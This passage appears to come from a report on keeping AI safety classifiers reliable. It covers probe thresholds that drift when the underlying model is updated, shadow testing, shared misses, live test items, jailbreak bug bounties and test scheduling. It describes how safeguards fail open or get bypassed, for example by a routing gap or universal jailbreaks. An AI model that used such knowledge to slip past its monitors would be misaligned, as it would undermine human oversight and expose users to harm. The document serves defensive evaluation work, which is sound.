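Hospitals have had this problem with image classifiers. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, warn that a new scanner or a software update can change clinically relevant measures even when a model's AUROC stays stable. Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from British screening services. But *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran the system at 12 sites without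 letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data that required a new threshold.

For safety classifiers, the most direct evidence comes from *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026). Shire and Kim trained each linear probe on 4,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and set its threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts. They then froze the probe and the threshold, replaced the language model with a later public version, and ran the same test prompts through both versions.

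The study covered 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for a total of 18 results, or cells. To reduce the effect of luck, Shire and Kim trained each probe five times and split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it. They counted a cell as failing closed if its false-positive rate at least doubled, and as failing open if the rate fell by half or more.

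Most updates in the first phase turned a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into a version that follows instructions. In that phase, 8 of 9 cells failed closed. The second phase mostly covered new releases and further training of models that already followed instructions, and 2 of its 9 cells failed closed and 1 failed open. The table shows seven of the 18 cells, with detection rates converted to miss rates.

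| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Miss rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 60% → 21% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 59% → 32% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | 3.2 | 58% → 43% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 63% → 57% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first instruction training | 5.9 | 29% → 10% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
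| OLMo 2 7B, next training stage | 1.05 | 17% → 16% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 26% → 64% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of 17.4 is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 divisions, so it differs from the ratio of the two average rates. AUROC fell by 0.0058 in the same cell, the largest change among all 18 cells.

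The last row is the most worrying because the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing almost two thirds. Its AUROC fell by only 0.004, slightly less than in the first row. A developer who looked only at AUROC could not have told which probe was blocking too much and which was letting harmful prompts through.

The miss rate fell in all ten cells that failed closed. Functional safety engineers would class these as safe failures. A team might respond by switching the classifier off, but users would probably notice the failures without a test.

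The direction of failure may depend partly on which activations the probes use. In the main second-phase results, each probe used activations averaged over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used those at the last position of the formatted prompt, three second-phase cells failed open and none failed closed. That analysis also chose new layers for some of the probes, so the change in position may not be the only cause. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that updates usually cause over-blocking.

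The two phases also used different kinds of updates and different prompt formats, so their failure counts do not show which updates are riskier. The researchers chose the first-phase updates without a written rule and set the cut-offs for failure after seeing the first scores. All the language models had open weights and at most 9 billion parameters. The study shows that a threshold can fail while AUROC barely changes, but not how often this happens in commercial systems.

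### How much damage each check revealed

Shire and Kim also compared several ways of detecting a failed threshold, which in effect measured test coverage for one failure mode. They used 156 first-phase cells, covering many layers of each model. On average, about 103 of these were damaged, meaning that the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check after the update | Damaged cells flagged | Undamaged cells cleared |
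|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | 1.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored harmless prompts over the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC rule, which applies Duan's cut-offs for a large drop and an unusable probe, flagged only two cells.

The general test was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions. It flagged the most damaged cells, but it also flagged nearly half of the undamaged ones, because scores can change a lot without affecting the share above the threshold. A team that got so many false alarms would probably start ignoring them.

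The comparison favours the checks based on the false-positive rate, because Shire and Kim used that rate to define damage. A different definition, such as a large loss of detection, would give different percentages. The 1.9% is not strictly proof-test coverage, because it includes safe failures and gives every cell equal weight. Layers of the same model are also unlikely to fail independently. Even with these reservations, the gap between 1.9% and 91.8% is wide enough to show that AUROC is a poor test of the threshold.

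### Estimating the false-positive rate from two numbers

The second check in the table needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold and follows five steps after an update:

1. Take the mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ of the prompts' scores before the update.
2. Run the same prompts through the updated model and take the new mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁.
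3. Work out how many standard deviations the threshold lies above each mean: z₀ = (T − μ₀)/σ₀ and z₁ = (T − μ₁)/σ₁.
4. Treat the scores as normally distributed, so that the estimated false-positive rates are 1 − Φ(z₀) and 1 − Φ(z₁).
5. Divide the new rate by the old one, and raise an alarm if the result is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim average this ratio over their five versions of the probe. In the invented example, if an update raises the harmless mean from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, z falls from 2.33 to about 1.53, and the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The change in the mean alone would have raised the rate to only 3.4%.

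A related model tests whether these two numbers, the mean and the standard deviation, really account for what happens. Instead of assuming a normal distribution, it shifts and stretches the actual old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation:

modelled new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In the second phase, the modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cells. A model that shifted the scores without stretching them came that close in 46. Many cells were easy, though, because their rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cells where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was right in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. The full model takes its new mean and standard deviation from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it explains the change rather than forecasting it. The five-step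 check is a fairer test because Shire and Kim judged it on harmless prompts that it had not used.

The second-phase test of the model is among the study's strongest results, because Shire and Kim registered their predictions before any second-phase evaluation scores existed. They also correctly predicted that the general test would clear fewer undamaged cells than the estimate. The failure counts and the 91.8% and 89.8% figures are descriptive and did not test any registered prediction. Shire and Kim registered their predictions as dated entries in their own private repository, which is weaker than using a public registry. They do report their failures. Of 107 predictions, 69 held, 24 failed, and the rest were unsupported, refuted or unresolved.

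Simply counting the stored prompts that exceed the threshold worked about as well as the estimate. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the count depends on only about ten of them, whereas the estimate uses every score. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for the number of harmless samples that a direct count needs:

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

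Here p is the false-positive rate and r is the acceptable relative error. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 samples, and a 0.1% rate takes 64,000. A developer with that many stored prompts can count the false positives directly, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

### What harmless prompts cannot show

Harmless prompts can't measure the miss rate, however many the developer runs. In the last row of the invented example, only the harmful scores fell, so both the estimate and the direct count would show no change while the miss rate rose from 5% to 17%. The developer has to run labelled harmful prompts and count how many score below the threshold in use to find that rise.

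A golden set already contains both harmful and harmless items, so the release gate should use the miss rate and false-positive rate at the deployed threshold. The set needs enough items of each kind to detect the smallest rise in either rate that matters. AUROC is still useful for comparing candidate classifiers before anyone has chosen a threshold. Shire and Kim also found that deliberate tampering can defeat some of these checks and repairs, so developers need to protect both their updates and their stored prompts.

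### Resetting the threshold

When the false-positive rate has moved, the easiest repair is to choose a new threshold. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them exceeded it. In all nine first-phase cells, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels or retraining.

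Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate back to target, but the probe for Mistral 7B then missed more harmful prompts than it had before the update. On the first dataset, it missed 60% before the update, 21% after the update with the old threshold, and 65% after the reset. Misses fell under the old threshold because the probe was flagging far more prompts of all kinds. On the second dataset, the corresponding figures were 29%, 11% and 37%. In the other seven cells, detection stayed close to its old level or improved.

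Retraining a classifier can also change its scores, so developers of text classifiers face the same problem. Berlin, who works at Cisco AI Defense, recalibrates every release on harmless samples so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate, such as 0.1% for a score of 0.5. In a trial on credit-card fraud data, the false-positive rates on unseen transactions were within 2.3% (relative) of their targets, which ranged from 0.1% to 10%. Detection must be tested separately because, as Berlin points out, a detector whose detection rate had collapsed would calibrate just as well.

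*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) compares the two kinds of fault using constructed scores. A large shift in the scores left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55%, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. When Varshney weakened the signal that separates the two classes, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of the loss. Because the scores were artificial, the experiment doesn't measure how often each fault occurs.

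Varshney suggests plotting each item's new score against its old one and fitting a line. If all the scores have shifted by the same amount, the line keeps a slope of 1 and only its intercept changes, so resetting the threshold should work. If the relationship between the old and new scores has weakened, the developer probably needs to retrain the classifier.

Resetting the threshold can also do harm if the reference prompts are wrong. Live traffic is easy to collect, but its share of harmful requests changes. Shire and Kim tried choosing a new threshold that flagged the same share of traffic as the old one. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, the method raised the threshold too far, and the probes missed 68% to 80% of harmful prompts. A developer using this method during a surge of attacks would weaken the classifier.

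*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026) reports a similar problem in detectors of faked speech. On one test set, an uncorrected detector rejected 78.7% of genuine recordings. Two methods of correcting its scores without labels raised that rate to 89.9% and 93.2%, because they matched the overall distribution of scores for real and fake recordings together instead of the distribution for real ones alone. Neither correction could change the equal error rate, a summary measure that, like AUROC, does not depend on the threshold in use.

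If a team resets the threshold before testing, it will not know whether the classifier had been failing open, or how badly. Green and Bell advise recording a valve's condition both as found and as left. Likewise, the team should measure both error rates at the old threshold, reset it, and measure them again.

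## What do shadow testing, live test items and red-teaming add?

A golden set contains only items that somebody has already collected, and developers often run it outside the live system. In shadow testing, a second classifier, the shadow, receives copies of live items and records its decisions, but only the deployed classifier's decisions take effect. Developers can also send known harmful items through the product as a user would, or ask a red team to search for inputs that get past the classifier.

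### Running a second classifier on live traffic

Shadow deployment is usually the first step in putting a new model into service, according to the *Tutorial on Flow-Based Network Traffic Classification Using Machine Learning* (2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with A/B testing, in which the new model makes real decisions for some users. The same comparison can also test the classifier already in use:

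1. Copy live items to the shadow, either all of them or a random share.
2. Log both classifiers' scores and decisions, but act only on the deployed classifier's decision.
3. Pick out the items on which the two disagree.
4. Ask reviewers to label those items under the current policy, without telling them which classifier flagged what.
5. Count the deployed classifier's errors and look for a shared cause.

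If the system copies items to the shadow classifier as they enter the deployed one, the shadow never receives traffic that bypasses the deployed classifier. During Anthropic's eleven-month gap, such a shadow would have received none of the contractors' chats.

Shadow testing's main advantage is that its conditions match those of a real demand, which is rarely possible when testing a valve. The shadow classifier receives current slang, the full conversation and any attached documents. In a case study of embodied agents, such as robots, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) reports that shadow runs revealed about 25 regressions per trial that isolated testing had missed. Eight of these involved unstable retries, which appeared only under live timing.

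Shadow testing can also reveal false positives quickly. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that checks AI agents' output for fabrication. On the first shadow run, one of its rules misfired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared. The developers fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. Those 26 days are good evidence about false alarms but not about misses, because a monitor that had stopped working would also have raised no alarms.

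Anthropic ran its production-grade system in shadow mode for a month from 1 December 2025. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the system flagged 0.05% of requests. This indicates how often the system would interrupt users, but not how many harmful requests it misses. If every flag was correct, the same rate could mean that 0.06% of requests were harmful and the system caught five in six, or that 0.5% were harmful and it caught one in ten.

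### Misses that both classifiers share

Suppose live traffic contains 1,000 harmful items, of which the deployed classifier misses 80 and the shadow classifier misses 50, with 40 missed by both.

| | Shadow flags | Shadow misses |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed classifier flags | 910 | 10 |
| Deployed classifier misses | 40 | 40 |

Reviewing every disagreement reveals only 40 of the deployed classifier's 80 misses. Both classifiers passed the other 40, so nobody reviews them. The team would know of only 960 harmful items and would calculate a miss rate of 4.2%, about half the true 8%.

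If the two classifiers' errors were independent, they would share only about four misses (8% × 5% × 1,000), and the disagreements would reveal 76 of the 80. Forty shared misses correspond to an error correlation of about 0.61, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

There appear to be no published figures for how often a safety classifier and its shadow miss the same items, but research on language models as judges suggests that 0.61 is plausible. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about safety, the correlation was 0.60.

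Using another company's model as the shadow may therefore help less than a developer hopes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer made more similar errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference. Both studies found that more accurate models tended to share more errors. A different type of model may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of judge tended to err on the same cases.

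A weaker shadow might reveal more. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07. But a weak shadow also makes many mistakes, and reviewers have to read the disagreements they cause.

An activation probe could also be a useful shadow for a text classifier, because in *Constitutional Classifiers++* a probe and a text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did. Anthropic used this difference to build a stronger combined classifier.

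### Common-cause failure

Engineers have a similar problem with redundant equipment. A plant may fit two shutdown valves in one pipe so that either can stop the flow. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as a build-up of deposits or a maintenance mistake, disables both. Engineers describe this risk with a factor β, the fraction of a component's failures that are common-cause failures. If the operator tests both valves at the same time, then:

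PFDavg ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

With λτ = 0.02, a single valve has a PFDavg of 0.01. Two valves that failed independently would have a PFDavg of 0.00013, but with a common-cause fraction (β) of 5% it is 0.0006, and with 12% it is 0.0013. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a β of 12% for shutdown valves, compared with 5% in an earlier handbook, though the number of common-cause failures varied greatly between installations. In this example, raising β from 5% to 12% lowers the pair of valves from SIL 3 to SIL 2.

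Shadow testing compares one classifier with another, so if both miss the same harmful item, the item gets through and the test doesn't detect the failure. A proof test can still reveal a common-cause failure in two valves, because the tester checks whether each valve closes rather than whether they behave alike.

Knight and Leveson raised this problem for conventional software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Some engineers had proposed testing two independently written programs on many inputs and assuming the output was correct whenever they agreed. Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification, then ran each on a million test cases in 1984. They judged the results against a separate, heavily tested program. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, but programs failed together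 much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Sometimes eight failed on the same input.

### Reviewing the agreements

To find misses that the two classifiers share, reviewers have to label a sample of the items that both passed. Labelling only the items on which they disagree would resemble discrepancy analysis in medicine, where researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only on patients whose results differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* says that this is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates.

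*Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a more careful use of a third test. A new test and an older one for respiratory infections gave 86 conflicting results. The third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the older one in 31. The researchers did not correct any results on this basis, partly because they had used the third test only where the first two disagreed.

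Sampling agreements can take a lot of work. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items were among 100,000 items in total, and both classifiers passed 98,000 of these, including the 40 shared misses. A random sample of 1,000 of those 98,000 would have only a one in three chance of containing a shared miss. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of about 7,000. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) treats a trusted label for every live item as impractical, so a team has to choose which items its reviewers check.

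One option is to sample more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold, then correct for the uneven sampling:

estimated shared misses = sum over groups of (misses found × items in group ÷ items reviewed)

If 30 of the 40 shared misses were among the 2,000 highest-scoring items that both classifiers passed, reviewing 400 of those items would reveal about six, giving an estimate of 6 × 2,000 ÷ 400 = 30 for that group. The other ten misses would be spread among 96,000 items, and a sample small enough to review would probably contain none of them.

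### Uber's procedure

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that includes a review of agreements. The guardrail is a language model that checks messages to and from a customer-facing AI agent, using written lists of what the agent may and may not do. It blocks attacks and, if the agent's owner chooses, requests outside the agent's purpose. Developers improve it mainly by editing the lists.

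A new set of lists first runs in shadow mode on a sample of live traffic. Pal and colleagues use disagreements between the shadow and active versions to choose which items to investigate, but warn that the disagreement rate is not an error rate. To estimate errors, they ask a stronger model to judge whether each message was permissible, without showing it the guardrail's decision. Independent adjudicators then examine every case where the judge and guardrail disagree and a sample of cases where they agree.

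Uber also separates the items developers use to improve the lists (the discovery pool) from the held-out items used to judge whether the new lists are good enough. Near-duplicates, related conversations and variants from one attack campaign stay in the same pool, which limits leakage. A new version must pass on curated, adversarial and production items, and a human reviewer must approve it, before it starts blocking a limited share of traffic.

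On the team's own benchmark, the first version missed 11.5% of the messages it should have blocked, the second 5.1% and the third 2.7%. The team tested each version on messages that had not influenced it. The third version also blocked 3.9% of legitimate messages, compared with 2.7% for the second.

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. These results are encouraging, but they are describing their own system and do not say how many items the adjudicators reviewed. They also do not report how many errors the adjudicators found in the sampled cases where the guardrail and its judge agreed, which would have indicated how many misses the two share.

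### Known harmful items on the live route

Antivirus users can check their software with the EICAR test file, a harmless file that vendors of mainstream products have agreed to treat as malicious. AMTSO, an antivirus testing organisation, explains in *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* that the file shows whether detection is configured correctly. Microsoft recommends it for checking that a device is connected and reporting to its security service.

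A developer could test a safety classifier in a similar way by sending a known harmful item from an ordinary account through every route that users take, and checking that the system blocks and logs it. Unlike an offline run, an item sent daily through the contractors' route could have revealed Anthropic's gap on the first day. A long document with the harmful passage at the end would show whether the system cuts off long inputs.

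The system must handle live test items like any others. If it recognises a test account and treats it differently, the test shows only that the special handling works. The developer should instead keep a separate list of the test items and use it afterwards to remove them from usage statistics and training data.

Test items take few resources, so they can be sent often. If they run automatically every few minutes and a failure sets off an alarm, they would arguably count as a diagnostic under Risknowlogy's conditions. Intermittent faults take more items to find. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing bug did at first, 100 items sent independently would have a 55% chance of encountering it, and about 370 would have a 95% chance.

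A blocked test item shows that the classifier is connected but is little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar harms, much as a partial stroke test shows that a valve moves but not that it seals. AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti Malware Testing* (2018) similarly explains that the EICAR file can be used to check installation but is of limited use for testing detection. Young found that guard models could do well on public prompts and badly on new ones, so well-known test items would be especially poor evidence of general performance.

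Airports use live test items more ambitiously, with software that projects stored images of weapons and other prohibited items into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the security officer notices them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative image library and enough pooled results for statistical analysis. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn that some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the test, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. A classifier might likewise flag a test prompt because of its stock wording and miss the same request in a real user's words.

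### Red-teaming and bug bounties

A red team tries to get past a system's safeguards, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to do the same. Both can reveal failures nobody had anticipated. They take skilled people many hours, so developers run them less often than automated tests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a programme in which participants looked for a single approach that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. A universal jailbreak had to get answers to all eight.

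| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Classifier that reads each reply with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 1 |
| Two-stage version of that classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Production-grade system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0 |

The production-grade system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the two-stage system's rate, they would produce one or none about half the time. The results are therefore only moderate evidence that the production-grade system improved on the previous generation, and very weak evidence that it improved on the two-stage system.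 Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between rounds, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours. If the chance of finding one were the same in every hour, this would give 95% confidence that similar participants would find fewer than one per 580 hours. The result is much weaker evidence about attackers with more skill, better tools or a stronger motive. The bounty for the two-stage system also produced no universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

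A clean result also loses value as new attacks appear. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. Between April and June, 15 new threat scenarios required updates, or about one every six days. Each round of updates followed a threat that the guardrail had missed in live customer traffic, so even a thorough red-team exercise in March would have been a poor guide to its performance in June.

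Automated attackers make red-teaming cheaper, but they may be a weak test. Pal and colleagues used several language models to attack Uber's guardrail, which blocked more than 85% of attacks even when the strongest attacker had the full list of permitted requests. However, the attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of the opening attacks, so a determined person might have got past the guardrail more often.

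### Which test reveals which failure

The table compares the four kinds of test on the failure modes listed earlier. The entries are judgements based on how each test works, not measurements. The shadow-testing column assumes that reviewers also label a sample of agreements.

| Failure mode | Golden set | Shadow testing | Live test items | Red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update to the language model under a probe | Yes, at the deployed threshold | Yes, if the shadow does not use the same probe | Only if the damage is severe | Possibly |
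| Wrong version of the classifier | Only if run on the live version | Yes, if the versions often disagree | Only with items that the versions treat differently | Unlikely |
| Supplier changes a rented classifier | Yes, if rerun on the supplier's service | Yes, if the shadow has a different supplier | Only if the change is large | Unlikely |
| Truncated input | Only with long items sent through the whole system | Yes, if the shadow receives the full text | Yes, with long items | Possibly |
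| Classifier bypassed on one route | No, if run offline | Only if the system makes the copy before the bypass | Yes, on every route tested | Only if testers use that route |
| Change in users' language or interests | Not until the developer adds recent items | Yes, but slowly for shared misses | No | Partly |
| New evasion method | No | Only if the shadow catches it or the sample includes it | No | Yes, if testers find it |
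| Policy changes, labels do not | Not until somebody relabels the items | Yes, if reviewers follow the new policy | Only with newly prohibited items | Only if testers know the new policy |

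## How often should a safety classifier be re-evaluated, and what stays hidden?

A developer who knew how often a classifier degrades, how much harm each degradation does and what a test costs could calculate the best interval between tests. No published method appears to do this for safety classifiers, but the proof-test formulas are a starting point. The numbers in the worked examples are invented, so the results are mainly useful for comparing one schedule with another.

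### The harm from one degradation

The earlier formula for extra misses includes the days until the fix. With τ as the test interval and r as the response time, both in days, the average delay is τ/2 + r:

extra misses = harmful items per day × rise in miss rate × (τ/2 + r)

In the invented service that receives 2,400 harmful requests a day, a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 30% causes 480 extra misses a day. In the table, the developer is assumed to take two days to fix the problem.

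| Test interval | Average days until the fix | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 17 | 8,160 |
| 7 days | 5.5 | 2,640 |
| 1 day | 2.5 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 2.02 | 970 |

Moving from monthly to daily tests prevents almost 7,000 misses. Moving from daily to hourly tests prevents only about 230 more, because the two days of repair already account for most of the delay. With daily tests, cutting the repair time to one day would prevent 480 misses.

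The formula assumes that the first test after the degradation reveals it. A test that draws a fresh random sample each time may need several attempts. If each attempt has a probability q of revealing the rise, then:

average hidden time = τ × (1/q − 1/2)

This is three-quarters of an interval when q is 80% and one and a half intervals when q is 50%. A frozen golden set doesn't get these extra chances, because items that don't reveal a fault in one test won't reveal it in the next unless the fault is intermittent.

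### Balancing the cost of tests against the harm

Let c be the cost of one test, C its coverage, λ the number of degradations per day, and L the harm per day while a degradation is live. Testing costs c/τ a day. Degradations that the test can reveal start at a rate of Cλ, and each does L × τ/2 of harm before a test reveals it. The part of the daily cost that depends on the interval is therefore:

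cost per day = c/τ + CλLτ/2

A shorter interval raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the best interval:

τ* = √(2c/(CλL))

The response time drops out because it adds the same harm whatever the interval.

Suppose that a test costs $500, mostly for reviewers' time, and reveals half of all degradations. The classifier degrades four times a year, and each degradation causes 480 extra misses a day. At $10 of harm per miss, that is $4,800 a day. The best interval between tests is then about six days.

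| Change to the example | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 days |
| Coverage of 10% instead of 50% | 13.8 days |
| Test costs $5 instead of $500 | 15 hours |
| Each miss does $1,000 of harm instead of $10 | 15 hours |

If a team discovers that its test has only 10% coverage, the optimal number of runs under the formula falls by more than half, because each run costs as much as before but prevents only a fifth as much harm. Running the test more often would not make up for the low coverage, because it would still miss the other 90% of degradations.

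The team would do better to improve the test. In the original example, testing every six days costs about $81 a day, and the degradations the test can reveal cause about $81 a day in harm before it reveals them. If the other half of the degradations stay hidden until a yearly rebuild of the classifier, on average one of them is active at any time, and the harm is $4,800 a day. Raising the coverage by one percentage point would save almost $100 a day, which is more than the cost of testing.

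Testing twice as often as the formula recommends, or half as often, raises the interval-dependent cost by only 25%, so an estimate of L that is wrong by a factor of four matters little. But for a classifier that guards against biological weapons, nobody can put a credible price on a miss, and an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of thousands. For such a classifier, it makes more sense to set a limit on how long a failure may last than to set a price.

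### A schedule with three layers

Developers can combine frequent, narrow tests with less frequent, broader ones, as in the three-layer scheme that Gabriel and colleagues set out for plants. For example, a classifier might degrade four times a year. A daily test on a golden set might reveal half of the degradations, and a quarterly audit, with newly labelled traffic and red-teaming, might reveal a further 30%. The remaining 20% would stay hidden until a yearly rebuild, in which the developer collects new data, relabels it under the current policy, retrains the classifier and replaces the golden set.

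| Layer | Degradations a year | Average time hidden | Live and hidden on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily golden set | 2.0 | half a day | 0.003 |
| Quarterly audit | 1.2 | 1.5 months | 0.15 |
| Yearly rebuild | 0.8 | 6 months | 0.40 |
| Total | 4.0 | | 0.55 |

The last column is the number of degradations a year multiplied by the average time hidden, in years. The 20% of degradations that wait for the rebuild account for 72% of the total. If degradations occur independently, the chance that at least one is hidden is about 40% at a random moment and about two in three just before the rebuild. The golden set could pass every day of the year despite these hidden degradations.

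| Change to the schedule | Live and hidden on average | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Golden set every hour | 0.55 | −0.5% |
| Golden set every week | 0.57 | +3% |
| Audit every month | 0.45 | −18% |
| Audit reveals 40%, leaving 10% for the rebuild | 0.40 | −27% |
| Rebuild every six months | 0.35 | −36% |

Hourly golden runs barely change the total, and weekly runs would make it only slightly worse. Moving ten percentage points of coverage from the rebuild to the audit would improve the total more than tripling the number of audits would.

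The coverages are guesses, so it is worth varying them.

| Revealed by golden set / audit / rebuild | Live and hidden on average | Share waiting for the rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 20% / 10% | 0.30 | 66% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 0.55 | 72% |
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 0.95 | 84% |
| 50% / 45% / 5% | 0.33 | 31% |

A degradation found only at the rebuild stays hidden four times as long as one found at the audit. The rebuild group therefore adds more total hidden time than the audit group unless it is less than about a quarter of the audit group's size, as in the last row.

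A more serious weakness is that the count gives every degradation equal weight, however harmful it is. Large rises in the miss rate are easier to detect, so those that go undetected until the rebuild may be small. If each of these raised the miss rate by two percentage points and every other degradation raised it by 20, they would cause only about 21% of the extra misses. Monthly audits would then be more worthwhile than more frequent rebuilds. But a small rise in the overall miss rate can come from a complete failure on a rare but very dangerous subject.

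The example also assumes that the rebuild clears every remaining degradation, but a retrained classifier may keep some of its blind spots. If the rebuild cleared only half of the degradations left for it to fix, the other half would accumulate at 0.4 a year, and the classifier would have about two after five years.

### Calendar, events or continuous testing

A calendar test can reveal a failure that nobody had any reason to expect. When a developer knows that something has changed, however, waiting for the next date on the calendar only prolongs the harm. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests testing at three points in an AI system's life:

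- when a model exceeds the previous state of the art, during training or after deployment
- after a significant change to a deployed system, such as a new tool, fine-tuning for a particular field, or a longer context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once)
- after an outside development, such as a new agent framework or a new way to get around safeguards.

This list is for AI systems in general and covers their capabilities as well as their safeguards. AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI models, offers it as a starting point for discussion rather than a firm recommendation.

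Duan recommends rechecking activation probes after any fine-tuning by default, and doing quick spot checks after quantisation. A company with many probes may not be able to recheck them all at once. When only 30% of the cells could be rechecked, using Duan's predictions to choose them caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternative methods did. Given the results of Shire and Kim, the check should measure both error rates at the deployed threshold.

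Event-triggered tests can be efficient. In the three-layer example, suppose 60% of the degradations waiting for an audit begin with one of four releases a year. An extra audit straight after each release would cut the number of live, hidden degradations from 0.55 to about 0.46. Monthly audits would do only slightly better, and they would require eight extra audits a year instead of four.

But an event can trigger a test only if the developer hears about it. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, from AI Frontiers, argues that the system for reporting jailbreaks does not work, so developers may hear about one late. One of its authors had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Anthropic's eleven-month gap had no triggering event because it was there from the start.

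Continuous testing removes the wait for the next test, but it still takes time to gather enough evidence of a change. *KAISEN* (2026) measured this delay for models that predict patients' medical risks. At the middle of three alarm settings, a continuous monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. Going from the most sensitive setting to the least sensitive cut false alarms more than fivefold, but it lengthened the average delay from about 1,800 patients to 3,400 and reduced detections from 41 to 38.

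Frequent tests on fresh samples also produce many false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a daily test will produce about 18 a year and an hourly one about 440. A frozen golden set avoids these false alarms when nothing has changed.

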